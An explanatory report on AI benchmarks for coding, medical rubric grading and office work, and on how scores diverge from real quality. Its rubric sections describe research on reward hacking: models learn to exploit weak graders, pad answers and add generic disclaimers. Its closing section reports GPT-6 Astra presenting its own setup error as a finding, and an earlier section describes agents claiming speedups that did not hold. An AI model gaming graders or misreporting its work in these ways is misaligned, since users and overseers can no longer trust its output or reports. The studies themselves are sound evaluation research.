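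METR found much less wrongful rejection than OpenAI did. Maintainers reviewed failed changes covering 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had deliberately picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. Together they show that SWE-bench scores were too low on some tasks and too high on others.

### Current models and stricter grading

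The best current evidence comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and so has a commercial interest in how people compare such products. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing down what they would require before merging a solution. Some requirements are blockers, which would stop a merge, and others only affect the score. Automatic checks cover whether a change touches more files than necessary, and whether the agent's own tests fail on the old, faulty code, as useful tests should. A second AI model judges qualities such as readability.

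One task shows what these developers care about. The agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning, but printed the remaining lines directly to the same place, as the old code did. The program behaves the same either way, so an ordinary test can't detect the problem. But if a programmer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had classed this problem as a blocker, meaning that it had to be fixed before the code could be accepted.

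In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported results for newer models on a harder version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, and no other listed model reached 30%. On the previous version, the top two had scored 54.6% and 53.3%. A solution gets zero if it fails any blocker and otherwise gets a weighted share of the points. Because of this scoring and the deliberately difficult tasks, the results can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates to tell whether its 24-point gap has narrowed. They do show that, on hard tasks, the strongest models available that month still often missed requirements that maintainers expect a contributor to infer.

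*SWE-Gate* (2026) uses separate sets of tests to check whether a repair works and whether it meets requirements that maintainers raised during review, such as staying compatible with existing code. Many repairs passed the first set but failed the second.

Both benchmarks turn parts of a maintainer's judgment into something a machine can score. Developers can now see and train for qualities that SWE-bench did not measure, but each FrontierCode task requires a working week or more of an expert's time.

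### AI-written changes in live projects

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 changes that six coding agents had proposed to make software in 582 live projects faster or less wasteful. Ordinary tests do little to show whether such a change worked, because a slow program and a fast one can give the same correct answers. Someone has to measure the speed, but only 11% of the changes came with a performance test.

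Maintainers merged 57% of the changes they had ruled on and gave no reason for 61% of their rejections. An agent's history in the project predicted the outcome far better than the content of the change did. Acceptance rose from 31–37% to 70% as an agent's track record improved. Qi and colleagues then reran 30 merged changes. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the software did with inputs that no test covered. The researchers had picked merged changes that altered a test, so these proportions may not hold for others, but they show that a merge can also be an unreliable measure of quality.

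Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, found less worrying results in 114,134 merged changes from 391 Java projects. Among changes of similar size in the same project, the odds that a change altered the tests were 1.65 times higher when an agent had helped. In the 95 projects they could build, the researchers detected no difference in how much of the new code the tests exercised.

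Agents added tests more often than people did, but modified or deleted old ones less often. Adding a test is fairly self-contained, whereas changing one requires understanding what it was for. Milanese and colleagues cite an experiment by Shang and others in which agents were good at repairing tests that failed, but did worst with tests that still passed even though they no longer checked the right thing. An agent that works until nothing fails gets no signal that such a test needs attention.

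Evidence on what happens after a merge is mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites Rahman and Shihab's finding that people modify AI-written code less often than human-written code, but more of those modifications correct mistakes than adapt the code to new needs. AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. An extra round can mean that the code was worse or that the reviewer was more careful.

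### Whether maintainers' standards are changing

METR judged code by maintainers' decisions to accept or reject it, but warned that maintainers' standards may shift substantially as AI writes and reviews more code. If maintainers came to accept whatever passes the tests, they would be redefining the task, and the gap between test scores and acceptance rates would close without any improvement in the code.

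So far, researchers have measured how much code people review, which is only indirect evidence of what they will accept. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged AI-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes. Maintainers seem to have become more cautious about AI-written code. Many projects have also adopted rules that allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it and take responsibility for the result, according to research reviewed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026).

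Other evidence suggests that review is becoming laxer. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and others in which individual reviewers approved more AI-written changes and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more projects now require a review but each reviewer reads less closely. In 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an AI-written change was the developer who had assigned the agent the work, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues found that the comparison with human-written changes reversed depending on whether they counted this developer as an independent reviewer.

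The effect of track records in Qi and colleagues' data is also ambiguous, because maintainers who accept more from a familiar agent may be responding sensibly to good work or may be paying less attention. None of these studies gave maintainers the same code at different times, so their results can't separate a change in standards from a change in the code.

Lower standards might also be reasonable. Many conventions exist because people have limited memories and have to read each other's code. METR suggested in 2025 that documentation, formatting and some other aspects of quality might matter less when AI does the work, because models have larger memories and work faster and more cheaply. METR thought this somewhat unlikely, since these qualities seem generally useful as projects grow.

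In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) goes much further and argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer. On this view, people can't find subtle errors in hundreds of lines of plausible code, so they approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. Their review then delays the change without making it safer, and a separate AI agent could check every change more thoroughly. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on agents resolving more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks, a figure affected by the faults OpenAI found. Monperrus also acknowledges that a model reviewing code may miss the same kinds of error it makes when writing code, and that teams could lose the informal conversations in which they share knowledge.

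The argument is stronger for some conventions than for others. A rule about line length mainly helps human readers, and a program can enforce it anyway. The rule about printing warnings protects against a future mistake that an AI agent could make as easily as a person, although an agent might find and repair the scattered lines with less effort. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) sets out a way to test this. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, gives an agent the same later task twice, once on top of code that the project's developers wrote and once on top of the agent's own earlier changes. If the agent did consistently worse on its own code, that would show that poor structure causes problems even when no person has to read the code.

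Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person is legally responsible. Those reviewers would have to understand how a change fits into code that people mostly no longer read, so they would depend on clear names and documentation at least as much as reviewers do now.

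## Open-ended answers graded by rubric

Most questions that people ask an AI model have no test suite and no single right answer. Someone who asks whether to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets could get a dozen different good replies. To train a model on such questions, developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and have a second AI model mark each criterion as met or not met. A rubric lists in advance what earns points, unlike the essay software in Texas, which learned from examples what mark a person would give.

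*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI developers use rubrics, traces the idea to education. Experts write some rubrics, but AI models now write most of them, and the results can be poor. The survey cites a test in which AI judges became 27% more accurate on average when researchers replaced machine-written rubrics with human ones. In another test, carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy at judging answers from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

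### Turning criteria into a reward

Suppose the rubric for the ibuprofen question has three criteria:

- the answer warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure (weight 5);
- it advises checking with a doctor or pharmacist (weight 3);
- it names another painkiller to ask about (weight 2).

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual way of turning the grader's verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1. Some rubrics also list undesirable features, and an answer earns their weight by avoiding them:

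reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

An answer that meets the first two criteria gets (5 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.8. Suppose it also claims that drinking milk with ibuprofen stops blood pressure from rising. The claim is false, but no criterion covers it, so the reward is still 0.8. If the other answers in the group average 0.6, the training update makes the whole answer more likely, including the sentence about milk.

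The rubric's author could add a criterion with a weight of 5 for avoiding false medical claims. The weights would then add up to 15. The answer would get 13 ÷ 15 = 0.87 without the sentence about milk and 8 ÷ 15 = 0.53 with it. This works only if the author thinks of adding the criterion and the grader knows that milk doesn't help.

### HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench, the best-known medical benchmark of this kind, in 2025. Its co-author Jason Wei proposed the verifier's law, and a checklist is one way to make a medical answer easier to verify. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics. The rubrics cover 5,000 conversations and contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

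Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion that applies to it, including the negative ones, divided by the most points it could earn. A harmful answer can therefore score below zero, though the average over all conversations can't.

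GPT-4.1, an AI model, grades the answers. To check its grading, physicians marked 29,511 answers against 34 criteria that recur across conversations, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.709, and found 0.707 when it repeated the comparison on a sample. The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising criteria the physicians marked as met and those they marked as unmet. Perfect agreement would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5 at best. The grader is clearly useful, but many of its decisions differ from those a given physician would make.

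### Errors by the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, tested what happens when a model trains against such a grader for a long time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large, automatically generated collection.

In each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but played no part in training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both subjects but cost substantially more to run, which is partly why developers often use weak graders.

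Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had just started to get credit for. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak grader, the share of wrong new credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters, instead of 7 billion, showed the same rise under the weak grader in medicine.

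The medical models' HealthBench scores fit this pattern. The original model scored 21.4%. Training with the weak grader raised this to 29.3% by step 200. By step 450 it fell to 27.7%, although the scores the weak grader gave had kept rising. The model trained with the strong grader reached 31.6% by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly gave credit and found three roughly equally common causes. The grader gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, inferred something the answer never said, or accepted a related topic in place of a specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

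In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader still marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and deleted whatever had met the criterion, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%.

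Graders also have biases, which are hard to study because many operate at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one known bias at a time, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and separately tracked the score without the bonus. Training with no added bias raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. In two of the eight combinations of bias and task, however, the model never learned to exploit the bonus.

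### What the rubric left out

All the errors so far are the grader's, and a better grader makes fewer of them. Mahmoud and colleagues next asked whether a strong grader was enough. They had the same panel of judges compare answers from the original model with answers from the medical model trained under the strong grader. The judges applied the rubric in one comparison and saw only the question and the two answers in the other.

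Judging with the rubric and judging without it each produced a clear majority for one answer on 432 of the 500 questions. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's answer on 373 of these (86%), but without it they preferred the original model's answer on 355 (82%).

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The table gives their average ratings for the researchers' own medical questions and for a repeat of the comparison on HealthBench questions.

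| Quality | Medical questions: before → after training | HealthBench questions: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

Some of this result depends on the instructions to the judges. The researchers told them to pay special attention to false claims, and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long one with several mistakes. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors without adjusting for length. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5, and one with three or four errors gets a 3. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters on average, against 2,086. They contained more false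 claims but also more claims altogether, and the researchers found almost no link between meeting more of the rubric's content criteria and a higher proportion of errors. Training may therefore not have raised the model's rate of errors per sentence, although a patient who acts on a false claim is no better off because the claims around it are true.

The judges were AI models rather than doctors, and the researchers trained each model only once. Still, the pattern was the same across all three judges, and conciseness fell too much for the wording of the instructions alone to explain.

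The way rubrics distribute weight may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had an AI model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 questions. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the answer to be accurate or to leave something out. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

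Training raised the share of the first kind of rubric criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, where the share met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add such advice to almost any answer without using any information about the patient's problem.

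HealthBench's physicians gave more weight (22.5%) to accuracy and restraint, and the two methods of judging conflicted less often there. The trained model still scored higher on HealthBench's criteria on 68% of questions with a clear result, while the judges without a rubric preferred the original on 57%. This comparison fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the questions and the people who wrote the criteria also differed. Nobody in the study retrained the model on the same questions with different weights.

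Even a perfect grader would not have solved this problem. If no criterion mentions length, a padded answer earns the same reward as a concise one with the same facts, so the task had become covering the items on a list. Training with the strong grader did limit the damage. In medicine, the overall rating GPT-5.4 gave the answers fell by about 0.95 points, compared with 2.26 under the weak grader.

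### When points can make up for each other

The way a rubric adds up its points may also contribute to the problem. An answer that includes the advice to see a pharmacist and the name of another painkiller, but omits the warning about blood pressure, scores 0.5. It gets half the reward even though the warning is the most important fact.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even sharper reversal in medicine. It trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on RubricHub's medical rubrics and measured the result on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The score on criteria written for each case rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The physicians' shared criteria, for whether the answer handles the situation appropriately, were not used in training, and the score on them fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of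 the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to get medical help should not be buried in a long text.

Cutting the answers by 42% didn't change the appropriateness score, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The paper's explanation is that each criterion is worth the same number of points however hard it is to meet, so a model scores best by meeting the easy ones. A reminder to drink plenty of water counts as much as recognising an emergency, though only the second takes clinical reasoning.

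The incentive was already visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and had them graded again. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups that match the stages of a medical consultation, and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the ibuprofen example, suppose the warning and the advice to see a pharmacist form a group worth 8 points. The answer without the warning would get none of those points and score 0.2 instead of 0.5. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer does something like delaying urgent care.

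Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised the appropriateness score from 26.0 to 36.8 and the case-specific score from 32.1 to 35.0. The untrained model still scored far higher on appropriateness, at 54.1, though its cautious answers missed most of what the individual cases called for. The grouping recovered about a third of the drop in appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding up the points contributed to the drop.

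The reversal did not occur everywhere. Judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model in creative and other writing, and they also preferred it in general conversation. In science, one AI judge chose the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other chose it in 90%. This disagreement is another reason not to treat an AI judge without a rubric as the final authority on quality.

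### The case for rubrics

A rubric lets outsiders see what the developer is rewarding. Mahmoud and colleagues could find that 90% of the weight goes to adding content because someone had written the criteria down. A single overall rating can also favour long or flattering answers, but it doesn't show how much weight each quality gets. A doctor who disagrees with a criterion can propose a different one, and a developer can see which criteria a model keeps failing.

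Training on rubrics can also raise scores on other tests. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on science rubrics and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Its score rose from 36.4% to an average of 40.7% late in training. When they trained it on conversation rubrics, its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general conversation, rose from 61.8 to 67.4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar gain on GPQA Diamond, but the score of the model trained on medical rubrics fell slightly on a medical exam, from 65.2% to 62.6%.

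The main alternative is to show judges two answers and ask which is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by having practising lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. An AI model wrote answers to each task at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' choices between pairs put the levels in nearly the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is perfect. Their rubric scores had an average correlation of only 0.150 and took more than twice as long to produce.

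This is strong evidence that lawyers recognise quality that those rubrics missed, but it may exaggerate the difference. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, points out that the three levels differed in every respect, which makes them easy to tell apart at a glance. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to catch that. Nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers either. A preference between two answers also gives clients and regulators no list of reasons to inspect, which brings back the problem of trust that makes institutions want scores.

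### Repairs tried in 2026

The simplest fix, used by Yang, Guo and colleagues in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to drop a new random selection of about 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. A habit that satisfies one vague criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, no longer raises the score every time.

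They trained models of three sizes and had a stronger AI judge apply the full rubric to questions from other benchmarks. Late in training, dropping criteria improved scores by up to 3 points on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and up to 7 on ResearchQA, which covers science. Scores still declined, but more slowly: the largest model's ResearchQA score fell 21.5 points from its peak when trained on the full rubric and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Because the stronger judge also followed a rubric, these results can't show whether the answers improved in ways the rubrics don't cover. Xia and colleagues provide some evidence on this from GPQA Diamond, where dropping half the criteria raised the late-training average from 40.7% to 45.0%.

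Xia and colleagues also found that a quality can decline even when the rubric includes it. In their conversation data, some criteria were for conciseness, but scores on these fell steadily as the total score rose, because other qualities carried more weight. To fix this, they compare answers separately on each broad quality, such as factual reliability or communication style, and weight the qualities equally. If a rubric has 8 points for facts and 2 for style, style then counts for half instead of a fifth.

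Where the original weights were lopsided, this worked better than dropping criteria, averaging 49.7% on GPQA Diamond late in training. On HealthBench, where the medical rubrics used for training had been more balanced, the two methods did about equally well. Equal weights are still somebody's choice, though, and a patient might reasonably care more about facts than style.

Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric revises the rubric during training. After each stage, an AI model reviews the answers and proposes clearer wording for any criterion that has led the grader to credit the wrong thing. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The system keeps a revision only if it brings the grader's judgments closer to those of a panel of reference judges. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model being trained fails most often, and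 credits a criterion only if the answer contains what it requires.

On PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, MetaRubric's accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than that of a fixed rubric with the standard training method. Most of that advantage disappears against Dr. GRPO, a different training method that doesn't revise rubrics. For the model with the 20.4-point gain, the standard method reached 51.6%, Dr. GRPO 70.8% and MetaRubric 72.0%. Fan and Yoon ran each version only once, so a difference of about a point could be chance. The rubric for this task included the correct answer, which makes responses easier to grade than most medical advice.

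*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix a rubric's defects before training begins, so developers could use it together with these methods.

Dropping, reweighting or rewording criteria does not by itself add a quality the rubric lacks. MetaRubric is designed to preserve what the original criteria require when it rewrites them, although it adds a separate check for relevance, coherence and concision. Xia and colleagues try to fill the gaps with a second AI model that has learned which answers people prefer overall. They remove the part of its rating that the rubric already explains and reward what remains. In their tests on general conversation, this usually produced better answers than training on the rubric or the preference rating alone. It also loses some of the rubric's transparency, because nobody can tell directly what the remaining part of the rating stands for.

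Benchmarks have started to deduct points for length. HealthBench Professional, a newer version for medical professionals, takes off about three points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000, according to the formula in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). The medical model KMed-31B averaged about 4,400 characters per answer and lost about seven points, while GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 3,100 and lost about three. This gives developers a reason to make answers shorter, but the formula deducts as much for a paragraph explaining when to call an ambulance as for a paragraph of padding of the same length.

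## Office jobs as self-contained tasks

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, tests how well AI models do paid work in 44 occupations, including counter and rental clerks. A clerk at a van hire desk takes bookings, explains late-return charges, checks the vans for scratches and serves whoever is next in the queue. A benchmark needs separate tasks with comparable results, but the clerk's day isn't organised that way. OpenAI therefore started from a list of the job's tasks, had experienced workers write requests with files attached, and had experts grade the resulting documents.

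### From the hire desk to a prompt

The list came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which gives 16 tasks for these clerks. OpenAI wanted occupations that people mostly do on a computer, so *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) used GPT-4o to label every task as digital or physical. GPT-4o labelled ten of the clerks' tasks digital, including computing charges, explaining fees and answering the phone. Each task had a weight based on how often clerks do it and how important and relevant it is.

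An occupation qualified for the benchmark if its digital tasks carried at least 60% of the weight, and rental clerks reached 63.9%. Each of their ten digital tasks carried at least 5.7%, so labeling any one of them physical would have excluded the occupation. Some labels could easily have gone the other way. GPT-4o labeled advising customers on the use and care of goods as digital, but greeting them and discussing what they want to hire as physical, although a clerk often does both by talking to someone across a counter.

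People with at least four years of experience in an occupation, and 14 on average, then wrote tasks based on their own past work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished document, spreadsheet or other file that a professional would hand over. In an invented example, a clerk at a van-hire company might receive a month of bookings and a price list, with a request for a table of double-booked vans and a letter offering each affected customer an alternative. In the actual job, the clerk might not learn of a double booking until two customers arrive for the same van.

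OpenAI used its models to screen each proposed task and warn the writer if the task didn't mainly involve a computer, seemed like only five minutes of work, or had no files attached. Writers could ignore the warnings. This screening suits a test of substantial work, and the finished tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. But a hire clerk probably spends much of the day in conversations that last a few minutes and produce no file.

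GDPval also leaves out work that requires proprietary software, personal information, communication between people or a lot of tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience but can't easily put into words. For a hire clerk, this excludes using the company's booking system, checking the customer's driving licence, talking to the customer at the desk and judging whether a nervous driver can manage the larger van. The 220 tasks OpenAI released publicly, five for each occupation, involve 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities but only 208 of its 1,470 specific tasks.

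Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that nobody should use the results to justify hiring or firing. They also tested the effect of complete instructions by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the context that the full requests had supplied.

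### Grading the documents

For GDPval's main measure, experts who work in the occupation rank unlabelled deliverables from models and professionals by how well they fulfil the request. An average comparison takes over an hour. The experts can consider layout, style and relevance without anyone listing those qualities in advance, which avoids some of the omissions found in rubric training, but they still see only the finished files. In the 2025 results, they judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time.

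Because expert comparisons are slow and expensive, OpenAI added an experimental automatic grader, which also chooses between two deliverables but has a rubric to guide it. A preference for the model's work scores 1, a preference for the professional's scores 0, and a tie scores 0.5. If an expert gives a score of H and the automatic grader gives A, then

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

The automatic grader's average agreement with experts was 66%, compared with 71% between the experts themselves. The gap is small, but both figures are fairly low on this scale, since a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The grader, built on GPT-5, also agreed less with experts about work from OpenAI's stronger models. OpenAI still recommends using human experts for grading.

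The need for an expert to check the work also determines how much time a model saves. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than professionals. Suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. If M is the model's time, R the review time, T the time the expert needs to do the task and w the share of attempts that succeed, the expected time is

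M + R + (1 − w)T

On average, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes and T was 404 minutes, and GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time. The expected time is therefore about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without a model. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been slower than without a model. The calculation leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's and judged that about 3% would be catastrophic if used in real life, for example because they insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis.

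### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project comes with a client's brief, input files and the work that a paid professional delivered. One brief asks for a new 3D model and pictures of the client's engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. The projects were already largely self-contained before they became part of a benchmark, because a client who hires a stranger has to write down what they want.

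Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in under a year the best rate rose from 2.5%, at the benchmark's release, to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Some of the rise may come from better tools around the newer models, including a second AI agent that criticises each draft until it accepts one or the budget runs out.

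The 2.5% for freelance projects and GDPval's 47.6% both date from 2025, but many of the freelance projects require skilled use of design, audio or 3D software, while GDPval covers a broad range of office occupations. The comparison suggests that a model's success depends heavily on which self-contained tasks the test designers chose.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then used it on newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help developers track progress. But an employer who relied on its pass rates would expect two or three times as much usable work as the models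 produced.

In one task, a client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture and delivered it with a crude 3D model that didn't match. An AI judge can miss this because catching it requires opening the 3D model in the right software and looking at its geometry, and current AI agents are weak at operating such software.

### The organisation around the task

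After a merger, someone in human resources has to determine the service dates of a group of employees, meaning the dates from which the company counts their employment. The calculation may be trivial, but the right answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, some of the information may be confidential, and a deadline affects whom to ask first. A benchmark that supplied one file with the conflicts already settled would test only the arithmetic.

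*Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton et al., 2026) uses this example to separate the technical difficulty of a task from the difficulty of doing it inside an organisation. It identifies six organisational conditions that can make work harder and counts how many of 522 prominent benchmarks claim to include each one. The sample consists of benchmarks that two industry indices track, that leading conferences singled out, or that at least two of five large AI developers report.

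| Condition | Benchmarks that claim to include it |
|---|---|
| Information that is scattered, contradictory or hard to put into words | 66 (13%) |
| Circumstances that change during the work | 45 (9%) |
| People with different aims or incentives | 44 (8%) |
| Deadlines, waiting and the order of steps | 34 (7%) |
| Limits on who may decide or approve | 27 (5%) |
| Dependence on other people's work | 19 (4%) |

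Only 118 of the benchmarks (23%) claim any of the six, and about half of those claim just one. Barres and colleagues found none in GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, because in both the model works alone and gets its materials at the start.

Benchmarks that do include a condition tend to simplify it. Contradictory information usually means conflicting documents, all of which the model already has. Knowledge held by colleagues appears in four of the 522 benchmarks, and tacit knowledge in two. Authority is often a written policy that the model has to follow, whereas an employee may have to work out which of two managers can approve a purchase.

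The share of benchmarks that claim any of the conditions rose from one of the 49 from before 2023 to 42 of the 129 from 2026, or 33%. Some of this increase reflects changes in what the industry indices track. Researchers also build many tests of this kind that never become prominent. In a separate sample of 523 benchmarks about organisations or games, 77% claim at least one condition. Wei's observation that benchmarks need to be easy to verify to become popular may partly explain the difference, because it is harder to score every model reliably and fairly when other people or agents can change the situation during a test.

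A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, did the coding for this study. It worked from the benchmarks' published descriptions and had to support each positive finding with a quotation. It didn't examine the tasks themselves, so it may have missed conditions that the descriptions omit. Two of the four authors, including Barres, work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with experts and evaluations and so has a commercial interest in demand for more elaborate tests. The study's description of GDPval, at least, agrees with what OpenAI wrote about the benchmark's limits.

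Leaving the organisation out of a test can also be good design. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can calculate service dates correctly should give every model the same complete information, because otherwise a failure could have several causes. But a good result should not be treated as evidence that the model can do the human resources job.

### Stating what a score supports

To prevent that mistake, *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes that benchmark reports make clear the strongest claim a score can support. Developers would specify the kind of work they mean to test, the model's setting, including its tools and materials, and the work product they score. They would also state what each leaves out.

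A SWE-bench score shows that an agent can write changes that pass the benchmark's tests, given a particular bug report and version of the code. It provides little evidence that the agent can clarify what users need, review other people's code or plan a release. A similar statement for GDPval might be that a model, given a detailed request and the necessary files, produced work that experts considered at least as good as a professional's about half the time. That statement is useful to a company that needs such documents, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a forecast about hiring clerks.

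Hua and colleagues also sorted 12,464 O*NET task statements into 18 kinds of work, such as analysis, advising and coordination, so that developers could describe what they test more precisely than as "office work". Coordination, for example, means aligning people, constraints and timing around shared work, but a benchmark may test only a proxy for it, such as scheduling.

The proposal depends on readers repeating the whole claim. OpenAI published GDPval's limits in the same paper as its results, but anyone can quote the 47.6% without them. Berman and Hirschman observe that people stop noticing the choices behind a number once they accept it, and the same applies here. A supported claim would at least give critics a specific statement to hold the developer to.

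### Work that takes judgment

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch marked their work against the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work had it come from an employee.

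The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but put too much information in a chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean one.

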